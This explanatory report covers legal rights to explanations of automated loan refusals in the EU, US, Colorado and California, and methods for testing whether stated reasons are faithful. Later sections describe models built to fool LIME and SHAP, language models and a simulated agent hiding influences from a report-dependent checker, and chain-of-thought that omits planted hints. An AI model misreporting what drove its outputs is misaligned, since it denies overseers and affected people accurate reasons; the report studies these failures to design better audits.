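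The applicant can complain to the authority or sue, and the authority can demand access to the bank's data and equipment. Fines for breaching people's rights of access can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These safeguards are strong on paper, but their effect depends largely on whether the authority has staff who can test a scoring model.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

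Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation from the *deployer*, the body that uses an AI system. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

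The right under Article 86 applies even if the decision is not solely automated. If a loan officer at the bank carefully considered each score and sometimes overruled it, the refusal might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but would still fall under Article 86. Article 86 adds nothing where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for the bank's fully automated refusals. It is also less detailed than the GDPR judgment about what an explanation must contain, and courts have not yet decided whether the "main elements" must be the factors that actually determined the score.

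The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and for most duties on high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so lawyers can argue about whether applicants may already rely on it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either include the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

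The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B does not allow it to say only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of employment" appears on the regulation's sample form, so the lender's "short time in current job" is specific enough.

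The commentary also describes how to pick the principal reasons from a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the applicant got 12 points for time in her job, where those people averaged 30, and 35 for payment history, where they averaged 40. She fell short by 18 points on the first and 5 on the second, so time in her job ranks first among the reasons.

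A network does not assign points to each input separately, so the bank needs a method for dividing the score among the five inputs. The commentary allows methods other than the scorecard comparison if they produce substantially similar results. But different methods can rank the same inputs differently, and the bank does not have to state in the notice which one it used.

If the bank took her payment history from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the bank to name the agency, disclose any credit score it obtained and used, and tell her that she can dispute errors in her report.

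An applicant who suspects that the stated reason is false can sue under ECOA and seek the bank's internal documents. The bank must keep its records of the application for 25 months after notifying her, and federal regulators can inspect them. She could not sue under Colorado's newer law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

### Colorado's two statutes

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect in its original form. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, attempts to amend it in 2025 produced no new final bill, and a working group then drafted a replacement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

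The earlier law imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists its other main duties as risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. These duties would have produced development-level process evidence, and SB 26-189 drops them. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the new law as decidedly narrower and focused on disclosure about adverse outcomes.

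SB 26-189 still requires some development records. Developers must tell the firms that use their systems about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. But a bank no longer has to assess in advance whether its network might discriminate. The law also does not require it to measure approval rates by group, although state discrimination law still applies.

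Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* imposes duties on a deployer when its system "materially influences" a consequential decision, which includes decisions about loans, jobs, housing and public benefits. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language.

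The same message must explain how the person can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. It must also explain two rights. She can ask for her data and have factual errors corrected, but the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to review the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the result, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output.

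Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan. Under the Act, the bank first discloses what kinds of data it used, and the customer must then ask for the data.

SB 24-205 required a deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The newer Act, SB 26-189, requires only a description of the decision and of the system's role, and leaves the details to the attorney general. Read literally, it would allow the bank to tell an applicant "we refused your application, and an automated system made the decision", which gives the applicant nothing to contest.

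Colorado's trade secret rule protects the applicant less than the EU's does. A deployer may withhold a trade secret if it tells her that it has done so, and it does not have to give the information to an authority instead. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, most deployers will first get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

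### Colorado's draft rules and the objections to them

On 11 August 2026, the attorney general's office published draft rules that would restore much of what the legislature had left out. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to state the principal reasons for a decision specifically and accurately. The draft gives "credit score and length of employment" as one example of a sufficiently specific reason. If a risk score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

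Under the draft, a deployer also breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision, or cannot accurately give the principal reasons. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons. The rule would therefore restrict which systems firms can buy, although it formally governs what they write to people.

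Under the August draft, a creditor that refuses a personal loan and sends a proper ECOA notice would not need to send a second explanation. It would only have to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The draft's stricter provisions on reasons would apply mainly to decisions that don't require a federal notice. The draft gives the example of a bank that sends a credit card debt to collections because a system inferred that the customer was unlikely to pay.

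An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups, including banks, objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time to prepare.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made the most detailed case for a delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the office later.

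Crenshaw's best argument concerns causation. The interim draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. This presumption would cover a loan officer who reviewed the software's output but reached the same answer on independent grounds. The Act requires that the output affect the outcome, and agreement between the two does not prove that it did.

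The firm can still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Only the firm could have kept such evidence. Seyfarth, a law firm, noted that under the August proposals organisations might have to preserve proof that a human exercised independent judgment. That seems a reasonable requirement for a firm that claims a person made the decision. The presumption makes no practical difference to the bank, because its network decides without human involvement.

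The Chamber also opposes naming each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, and would prefer categories like "public records". It says firms with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source. This may well be true of data that passed through several brokers, but an applicant who wants to correct an error needs to know who supplied the data.

Crenshaw also objects to giving people their final scores, because someone could use the scores to reconstruct a firm's model. One score reveals very little, but thousands of scores matched with their inputs would be enough to build a rough copy.

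Under the Act, a human reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also, among other things, consider primary evidence and have access to the principal factors behind the output. Crenshaw mistakenly writes that the Act requires only the training and authority.

In joint comments filed in October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. The Act's wording gives some support to this concern, since the bank could refuse human review as commercially unreasonable and the applicant could not sue to get it.

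No public report of final rules had yet appeared in early December 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the office must adopt them before 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The signed Act applies to decisions made on or after that date. It does not make the date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes the date as conditional.

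A lawsuit by the AI company xAI has caused some confusion about the date. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge SB 24-205, that the litigation was continuing in October, and that enforcement was suspended. The suit targeted the earlier statute and began before its replacement, SB 26-189, became law, so a suspension in that case would not by itself delay the new Act. The attorney general's office has kept to the January date.

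### California's rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also begin to apply on 1 January 2027. They are part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), so they cover only businesses above certain thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists the thresholds as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's Act has no minimum business size.

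California's rules also require the software to play a larger role in the decision than Colorado's Act does. The system must substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business decides without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A bank could therefore avoid California's rules by employing competent loan officers with real discretion, but Colorado's Act might still apply.

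Before it uses the system, the business must give the consumer a notice that includes which categories of personal information affect the output and what happens if she opts out. After a decision, she can ask how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This is close to the EU's requirement to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", although she has to ask for it. The business must generally also let her either opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the decision.

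The bank may owe its applicant none of this, because the CCPA exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what people put in a personal loan application. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's Act covers data sets that California exempts, and predicts that Colorado's rules will therefore have a wider influence on AI policy.

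### What the bank would tell the applicant

Suppose the applicant had been in her job for eight months and scored 0.46, below the cut-off of 0.50. The bank reran the network with longer times in the job and found that she would have passed at 26 months. The table shows the main information the bank would have to give her, leaving out contact details and standard legal notices.

| Law | When | Core of the message |
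|---|---|---|
| GDPR | When she asks | "A program alone decided your application. It combined your income, debt, payment history, postcode and time in current job into a score of 0.46, and we refuse scores below 0.50. With 26 months in your job and everything else the same, you would have passed. You may ask for a person to intervene, give your view and contest the decision." |
| AI Act, Article 86 (if a loan officer made the final decision) | When she asks | "A program scored your application at 0.46. Our loan officer considered that score and refused the loan, mainly because of your short time in your current job." |
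| ECOA | Within 30 days of her completed application | "We have refused your application. Principal reason: length of employment." |
| Colorado, with the August draft rules | Within 30 days of the decision | The ECOA message, and: "We used an automated system. This link gives its name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You may ask for your data, correct factual errors and request human review." |
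| California (if the bank's data were not exempt) | Notice before use; details when she asks | "We used the system to decide whether to lend to you. It processed these five facts in the following way and gave a score of 0.46, which was the only basis for our refusal. You may appeal to a person who can overturn it." |

The GDPR message is the most useful to her, because she learns from it what would have changed the result. The ECOA message is the shortest, but she gets it even if she doesn't know to ask for it.

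She could not learn from any of these messages whether a different postcode would also have got her the loan. Regulation B forbids the bank to leave out a principal reason, and the GDPR requires it to describe what it actually did. But somebody would have to rerun the network on her file with a different postcode to catch an omission.

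## Testing whether a stated reason drove the decision

The bank's network outputs only a score. The phrase "short time in current job" comes from a separate program that the bank runs afterwards. Many such programs use *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, so the bank can name the input that counted most against the applicant. Other programs search for a change to the application that would have led to approval. Both kinds can work without access to the network's internals, by sending it altered applications and recording how the score changes. Explanations produced this way describe how the network behaves, not how it calculates the score.

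### Three ways to produce an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused applicant, the program would make many altered copies of her application, score each with the network, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original. It would then look for a simple weighted sum g that comes close to the network's scores f, by minimising

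Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

over the copies z, where π(z) is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of inputs in g keeps it readable.

A good fit shows only that g tracks the network for applications like hers. The network may compute nothing like g, and the coefficients may not hold for other applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the score bends sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful weighted sum, although users can measure the fit on the altered copies. Someone must also decide what counts as close. Copies within a few months of her eight months in the job could give a different coefficient for time in the job than copies that range over twenty years.

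Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. In a version that suits lending, the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a reference applicant. The program switches inputs one after another from the reference values to hers, and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order. For input i, this gives

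φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the reference applicant scores 0.62 and differs from the refused applicant only in postcode and time in job. With the refused applicant's time in job, the reference score falls to 0.57. With her postcode instead, it falls to 0.49, and with both it falls to 0.46, the refused applicant's actual score. Switching time in job lowers the score by 0.05 if it is switched first and by 0.03 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.04. Switching postcode lowers the score by 0.13 if it is switched first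 and by 0.11 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is −0.12. The two values add up to the full gap of −0.16.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up in this way and have three attractive properties. The contributions sum exactly to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's Shapley value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes the meaning of v(S) as given. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which calculates reasons for credit refusals this way, notes that an exact sum does not show that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

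*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. The EU Court of Justice later suggested this kind of statement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Anyone who can run the network can check a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't establish that the input it mentions mattered more than the others.

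### Explanations that disagree

These methods often give different answers about the same decision. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists reported encountering this problem in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements across six methods and four benchmarks in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. It also argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. LIME and SHAP can therefore name different inputs without either malfunctioning.

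Inconsistent results from a single method are harder to excuse. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and applicant, each time comparing the applicant with a new sample of 100 people from the data. On a credit dataset with ten inputs and a neural model, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. In one example from another lending dataset, the first run attributed the decision to the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second attributed it to savings, the current account and credit history. That example was unusual for its dataset, where the usual top-ranked input came first in about 96% of runs.

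Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the comparison group as a few typical people, and the explanations varied much less between runs. But on the ten-input dataset, the top three inputs in between 78% and 90% of these explanations differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold. An inspector who gets the same reason on two runs could therefore still have a reason that depends on a crude summary of the comparison group.

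The bank can avoid the random element by scoring all 32 combinations of the five inputs against one fixed reference, but it still has to choose that reference. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo illustrated a similar procedure using a strong applicant as the reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off, since the notice should explain where the applicant fell short of approval. Their argument is sensible, but Regulation B does not require lenders to use such a reference.

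Explanations also vary between models that make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models with matching predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Both explanations can be right, since two lenders can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. But a bank cannot explain its neural network by explaining a simpler model that makes the same predictions.

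Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can also conflict, so they may not settle these disputes for a regulator. Suppose a bank's network rejects anyone who has either heavy debts or missed payments, and an applicant has both. The bank names only debt as the reason. If a tester lowers her debt and changes nothing else, the network still rejects her, which suggests that debt was irrelevant. If the tester keeps her debt and fixes everything else, the network also rejects her, which suggests that debt was decisive. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" leaves open what it claims, and that the explanation's purpose should determine this. If the rule does not specify a test, the bank can pick whichever one its explanations pass.

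### Explanations that a firm can choose

A firm that wants to look innocent can exploit this freedom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argued that the ordinary ambiguity of explanations lets such a firm give reasons that nobody can contest, so it does not need to attack a particular explanation method.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender finds five altered versions of her application that its model would approve. The one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. If the lender ranks the versions by number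 of changes, it should report the one that changes her gender as its explanation. If it ranks them by a common measure of distance, the other version is slightly closer to her original application, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both rankings are defensible, and the lender can choose between them after seeing the list.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could detect this kind of cherry-picking. Detection was very limited even with full access to the explanation procedure, because valid explanations often varied more among themselves than cherry-picked ones differed from the rest. The researchers recommend that firms commit in advance to a reproducible explanation procedure. An auditor who can run the model can also test the decision more directly by changing the applicant's gender and seeing whether the decision changes.

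Firms can also design a model to mislead the methods used to explain it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that based its decisions on race alone. LIME still ranked an irrelevant input first in every test case from a US criminal justice dataset, and SHAP failed to rank race first in 84% of them. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the result on that dataset and found combinations of the two methods that detect such bias considerably better. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the deception on lending data as well, and tested a new measure that scored the true explanation above the false ones every time, whereas an older measure sometimes scored a false one higher.

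These results against a known trick are encouraging, but the tricks have also advanced. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2025 method that gives auditors and affected people systematically different pictures of the same model.

### Correlated inputs

Honest firms can also get misleading attributions, because inputs such as income, postcode and time in job are often correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the model's expected score given the inputs already known, which accounts for these correlations. To simplify the calculation, they suggested treating the inputs as independent, which can produce different reasons for the same decision.

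A network might look only at postcode and give 0.40 to applicants from poor areas and 0.60 to everyone else. Thirty per cent of all applicants live in poor areas, but 60% of those who recently changed jobs do. The average score is therefore 0.54 overall and 0.48 for recent job-changers. Under the original definition, learning that an applicant from a poor area recently changed jobs lowers her expected score by 0.06 if we don't yet know her postcode, and doesn't change it if we do. Time in job gets the average of these two effects, a Shapley value of −0.03, although the network ignores it. The bank could calculate this value correctly and still report "short time in current job" as a reason for its decision.

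Treating the inputs as independent gives time in job a value of zero, which is correct if the legal question is which principles the bank "actually applied". But the network must then score mixtures of two people's data, such as a new graduate's job history with a retired executive's income. It may have seen nothing similar in training, so its scores for them may reveal little about real decisions. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlation alone can make methods disagree, even about an input that the model simply multiplies by a constant. The credit procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence* keeps related fields together but does not check whether combinations of fields from different groups are plausible.

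### Changing one input at a time

A *counterfactual test* changes one input, leaves the rest alone and records whether the decision changes. It needs no attribution method, and an inspector can apply it to any reason that names an input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turn the idea into a number. The influence of input j is the probability that replacing it changes the output:

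Δⱼ = P( M(x with input j replaced by v) ≠ M(x) )

M is the model, x is the original application, and v is a replacement value drawn at random from a chosen set. If the tester draws n values, the estimate D̂ⱼ is simply the share of them that change the decision. Its variance is

Var(D̂ⱼ) = Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ) / n

An auditor applies this method to the bank's refused applicant. She draws 20 values for time in job at random from other applicants' files, inserts each into the refused application and runs the network. One of the 20 leads to approval. She then does the same with postcodes, and 14 of the 20 lead to approval. The estimated influence is therefore 0.05 for time in job and 0.70 for postcode.

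A bank told a rejected applicant that she would have passed with 26 months in her job. This was true, but 26 months was the only job length that led to an approval. The network would have refused her again at three years and at ten. A network's score can rise and fall as one input grows, so one true counterfactual may describe a narrow exception.

Twenty trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. The standard errors are about 0.05 for time in job and 0.10 for postcode. Exact 95% confidence intervals run from 0.1% to 25% for time in job and from 46% to 88% for postcode. The intervals do not overlap, so the auditor can be confident that postcode had more influence. The network always gives the same answer for the same application, so all the uncertainty comes from which replacements she drew. Running 2,000 trials for each input would reduce the standard errors to about 0.005 and 0.01.

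More trials would not help if the replacements came from an unsuitable set. Postcodes from neighbouring streets might change few decisions, while postcodes from the whole country might change many. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, generating replacements differently hardly changed the average scores but did change the estimates for individual inputs. The bank and the auditor should therefore agree on the source of replacements before the test. Correlated inputs are also a problem, because combining a new postcode with the original income may describe an unlikely applicant.

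### When inputs work together

The bank could also argue that time in job may have mattered in combination with another input, and that the auditor missed this by changing one input at a time.

Testing one input at a time can miss what caused a decision. If a network refuses anyone who has either heavy debts or missed payments, it will still refuse an applicant with both when only one is changed. Each input therefore has an influence of zero when tested alone, although the two together caused the refusal. Only a test that changes both at once would detect their influence.

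Shapley values do give such inputs some weight, but they can mislead in the opposite case, where a penalty applies only if two problems occur together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score. Late payments alone add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries alone add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint penalty evenly, giving each problem 2 points, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either problem in the joint penalty would remove all 4 points, which testing one input at a time would have revealed. If the applicant's credit use was recorded incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

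The auditor can test every combination of inputs in the bank's network. Five inputs form 31 different groups, and 20 trials for each would take 620 runs. Suppose she finds that changing time in job along with any other input flips no more decisions than changing the other input alone. The bank then has no combination to cite in support of its stated reason, so that reason fails. But the number of groups doubles with each extra input, so nobody could test them all for a model with several hundred inputs. An auditor of such a model would have to test only pairs that she has some reason to suspect.

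### Which reasons to check

A regulator with thousands of refusal letters and a limited budget cannot test every input behind every letter. It could test only the reasons the bank gives, but Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards the bank for leaving reasons out.

They studied language models that answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. A checker measures the actual influence by counterfactual test and compares the two. Their *Counterfactual Brier Score*, named after a standard score for weather forecasts, adds up the squared errors. For m inputs with reported influences pⱼ, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

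1 − (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)²

Suppose the bank reports 0.9 for time in job and zero for everything else, and the tests show 0.05 for time in job, 0.70 for postcode and zero for the other three. The squared errors are 0.7225 and 0.49, and the score is about 0.76. The score is fairly high even though the report is misleading, because the bank gets credit for correctly reporting zero for three inputs that didn't matter. A regulator should look at the individual errors as well as the total.

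If the checker tests every input, or picks inputs without looking at the report, the reporter does best by reporting each input's true influence. The expected squared error for input j is (pⱼ − Δⱼ)² plus the variance of the checker's estimate, where pⱼ is the reported influence and Δⱼ is the true influence. The reporter cannot affect the variance, so the expected error is lowest when pⱼ equals Δⱼ.

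If, however, the checker concentrates on inputs that the report rates as important, the bank's best strategy is to report that no input mattered. Suppose postcode has a true influence of 0.70 and the checker runs three trials per input. Three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest report will be slightly off, with an expected loss of 0.70 × 0.30 / 3, or 0.07, per check. If the bank reports zero, nobody checks postcode and the bank loses nothing. Paying a bonus for each reported input that the checker tests does not solve the problem, because it encourages the bank to exaggerate the influence of inputs that have none.

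Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reserve a share α of the checks for inputs chosen regardless of the report. The total number of checks stays the same, but reporting zero no longer guarantees that an input escapes. If these checks are spread evenly over the inputs, honesty beats reporting all zeros whenever α exceeds

1 / (1 + B), where B = (ΣΔⱼ)(ΣΔⱼ²) / (m ΣΔⱼcⱼ)

and cⱼ is the variance of the estimate for input j. In their experiments, a share of 10% was almost always enough. That figure does not carry over to every case. With the bank's two influences of 0.05 and 0.70, the formula requires about 40% if the checker runs three trials per input, but only about 9% with twenty. More trials make honesty cheaper, so a regulator who wants to keep the random share small should test each chosen input thoroughly.

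The researchers measured influences for five language models, three from Qwen and two from DeepSeek, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Average scores were 0.97 for arithmetic, 0.78 for questions that combine several paragraphs, 0.71 for questions about social stereotypes and 0.46 for yes-or-no questions that need background facts. Individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.86 on the yes-or-no questions.

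A simulated agent then chose whichever report would score best. When the checks depended on the report, the agent falsely reported zero influence for 36.9% of inputs. The other 63.1% count as truthful, but they include any inputs that had no influence, for which zero is the correct answer. When 10% of the checks were random, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful, and when all the checks were random, every report was. Two other scoring formulas gave much the same pattern, so a regulator could adopt the checking rule without this particular score.

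The language models almost always hid influences under the first rule and reported them under random checks when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report. They responded much more weakly when the researchers described only the checking rule. These experiments are therefore better evidence about what the rules reward than about how today's models behave when they aren't shown the rewards. A bank with lawyers and a compliance department is more likely than these models to work out the rewards for itself.

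Checking only the inputs a model reports can miss others that affected its answer. In one stereotype question, Helen and John interview for an engineering job, Helen does badly in the mathematics and John does well, and the model has to say who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and gave gender an importance of zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' identities. A checker who followed its report would never have tested gender. The change proves that the report was wrong about what affected the answer, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because swapping the identities may also have changed which answer was correct. A low score also doesn't show whether a model is hiding an influence or is mistaken about itself.

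A regulator of lenders should therefore test some inputs that the refusal letter does not mention. Suppose it runs one test per letter and, in 10% of tests, chooses the input at random from all five. An unmentioned postcode then has a 2% chance of being tested in any given letter, and about an 87% chance of being tested at least once across 100 randomly chosen letters. If the regulator tests only the stated reason, it will never test an unmentioned postcode, however many letters it examines.

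If an honest mention of postcode could lead to a discrimination claim, the bank has more at stake than a score and may accept a small risk of being caught omitting it. The regulator may therefore need a larger random share or a heavier penalty than the formula gives. Zhang and colleagues allow the random checks to favour especially sensitive inputs or those that reporters have often left out, and postcode would be an obvious candidate. The regulator should draw the inputs to check from the full list that the network receives, because an input missing from the list can never be tested.

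## Reasoning text and internal measurements in language models

Unlike the bank's network, language models can write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose the public lending agency replaces its network with a language model and gives it the applicant's file as text. The model writes a page about her debts, her income and her eight months in the job, then refuses the loan. Researchers call this page a *chain of thought*, and the agency wants to use it as its statement of reasons.

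A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and every token it has written becomes input for the next. Reasoning can therefore help to produce an answer only if it comes before the answer. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT gave its yes or no first, so its rationales could not have contributed to the answers. The reasoning in the agency's text comes before the refusal, so it could have contributed. But each token also results from a large internal calculation, which may have fixed the refusal before the model wrote anything about the applicant's job.

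### A proposal for American agencies

Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, considers whether chain-of-thought prompting could help American agencies satisfy judicial review. She sets three conditions. The model's decisions must fit the evidence and be no more biased than a human official's. Its explanations must be detailed enough for another model or a person to replicate the result, at least in theory, which protects against invented facts and capricious outcomes. The explanations must also be faithful to the process the model followed, because *Chenery* bars post hoc rationalisation.

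An agency could prompt the model with a similar problem that has the intermediate steps worked out, which takes staff time for every new kind of case. It could also add "think step-by-step" to the prompt, or tell the model to split the problem into smaller ones and solve the easiest first.

Ping doubts that any of this is ready. Models sometimes start reasoning correctly and then change direction near the end. Writing out steps also raises a model's internal confidence, which makes invented facts harder to detect, and officials tend to defer to a plausible explanation. Another post on Notice & Comment, the administrative law blog that published Ping's essay, argues that the US environmental regulator could not base a stricter ozone limit on ChatGPT's answers alone, because a chatbot can draw plausible reasons from existing writing about ozone, and a court would expect a thorough agency record.

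A court can check the facts and level of detail by comparing the text with the applicant's file. That comparison can't establish fidelity, so researchers have developed experiments to measure it.

### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper, reordered the options in a set of sample questions so that the right answer always came first. Models followed the pattern on new questions but gave other reasons for their answers.

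Later experiments mostly use explicit hints, such as a note that a professor favours option C. The researchers ask each question with and without the hint. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence, and calculate

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the text attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

*CRoS* (2026) adds some precautions. It hints only at wrong answers, uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, and keeps them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

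Young (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Lie to Me*. He tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a user's stated opinion, models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. Young contrasts his results with a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

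*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were significantly more likely than ordinary models to mention cues that had influenced their answers. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A loan applicant needs to know about both harmful and helpful influences on a decision, because she may want to dispute even a proper ground for it.

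Young also searched the reasoning text and final answer of each response for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an agency that sent the applicant only the model's final answer would often omit an influence that appeared in the reasoning.

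### How the scoring changes the result

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the 10,276 cases in which his models had switched to the hinted answer in three ways. A list of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had actually served as a reason, found an acknowledgement in only 69.7%.

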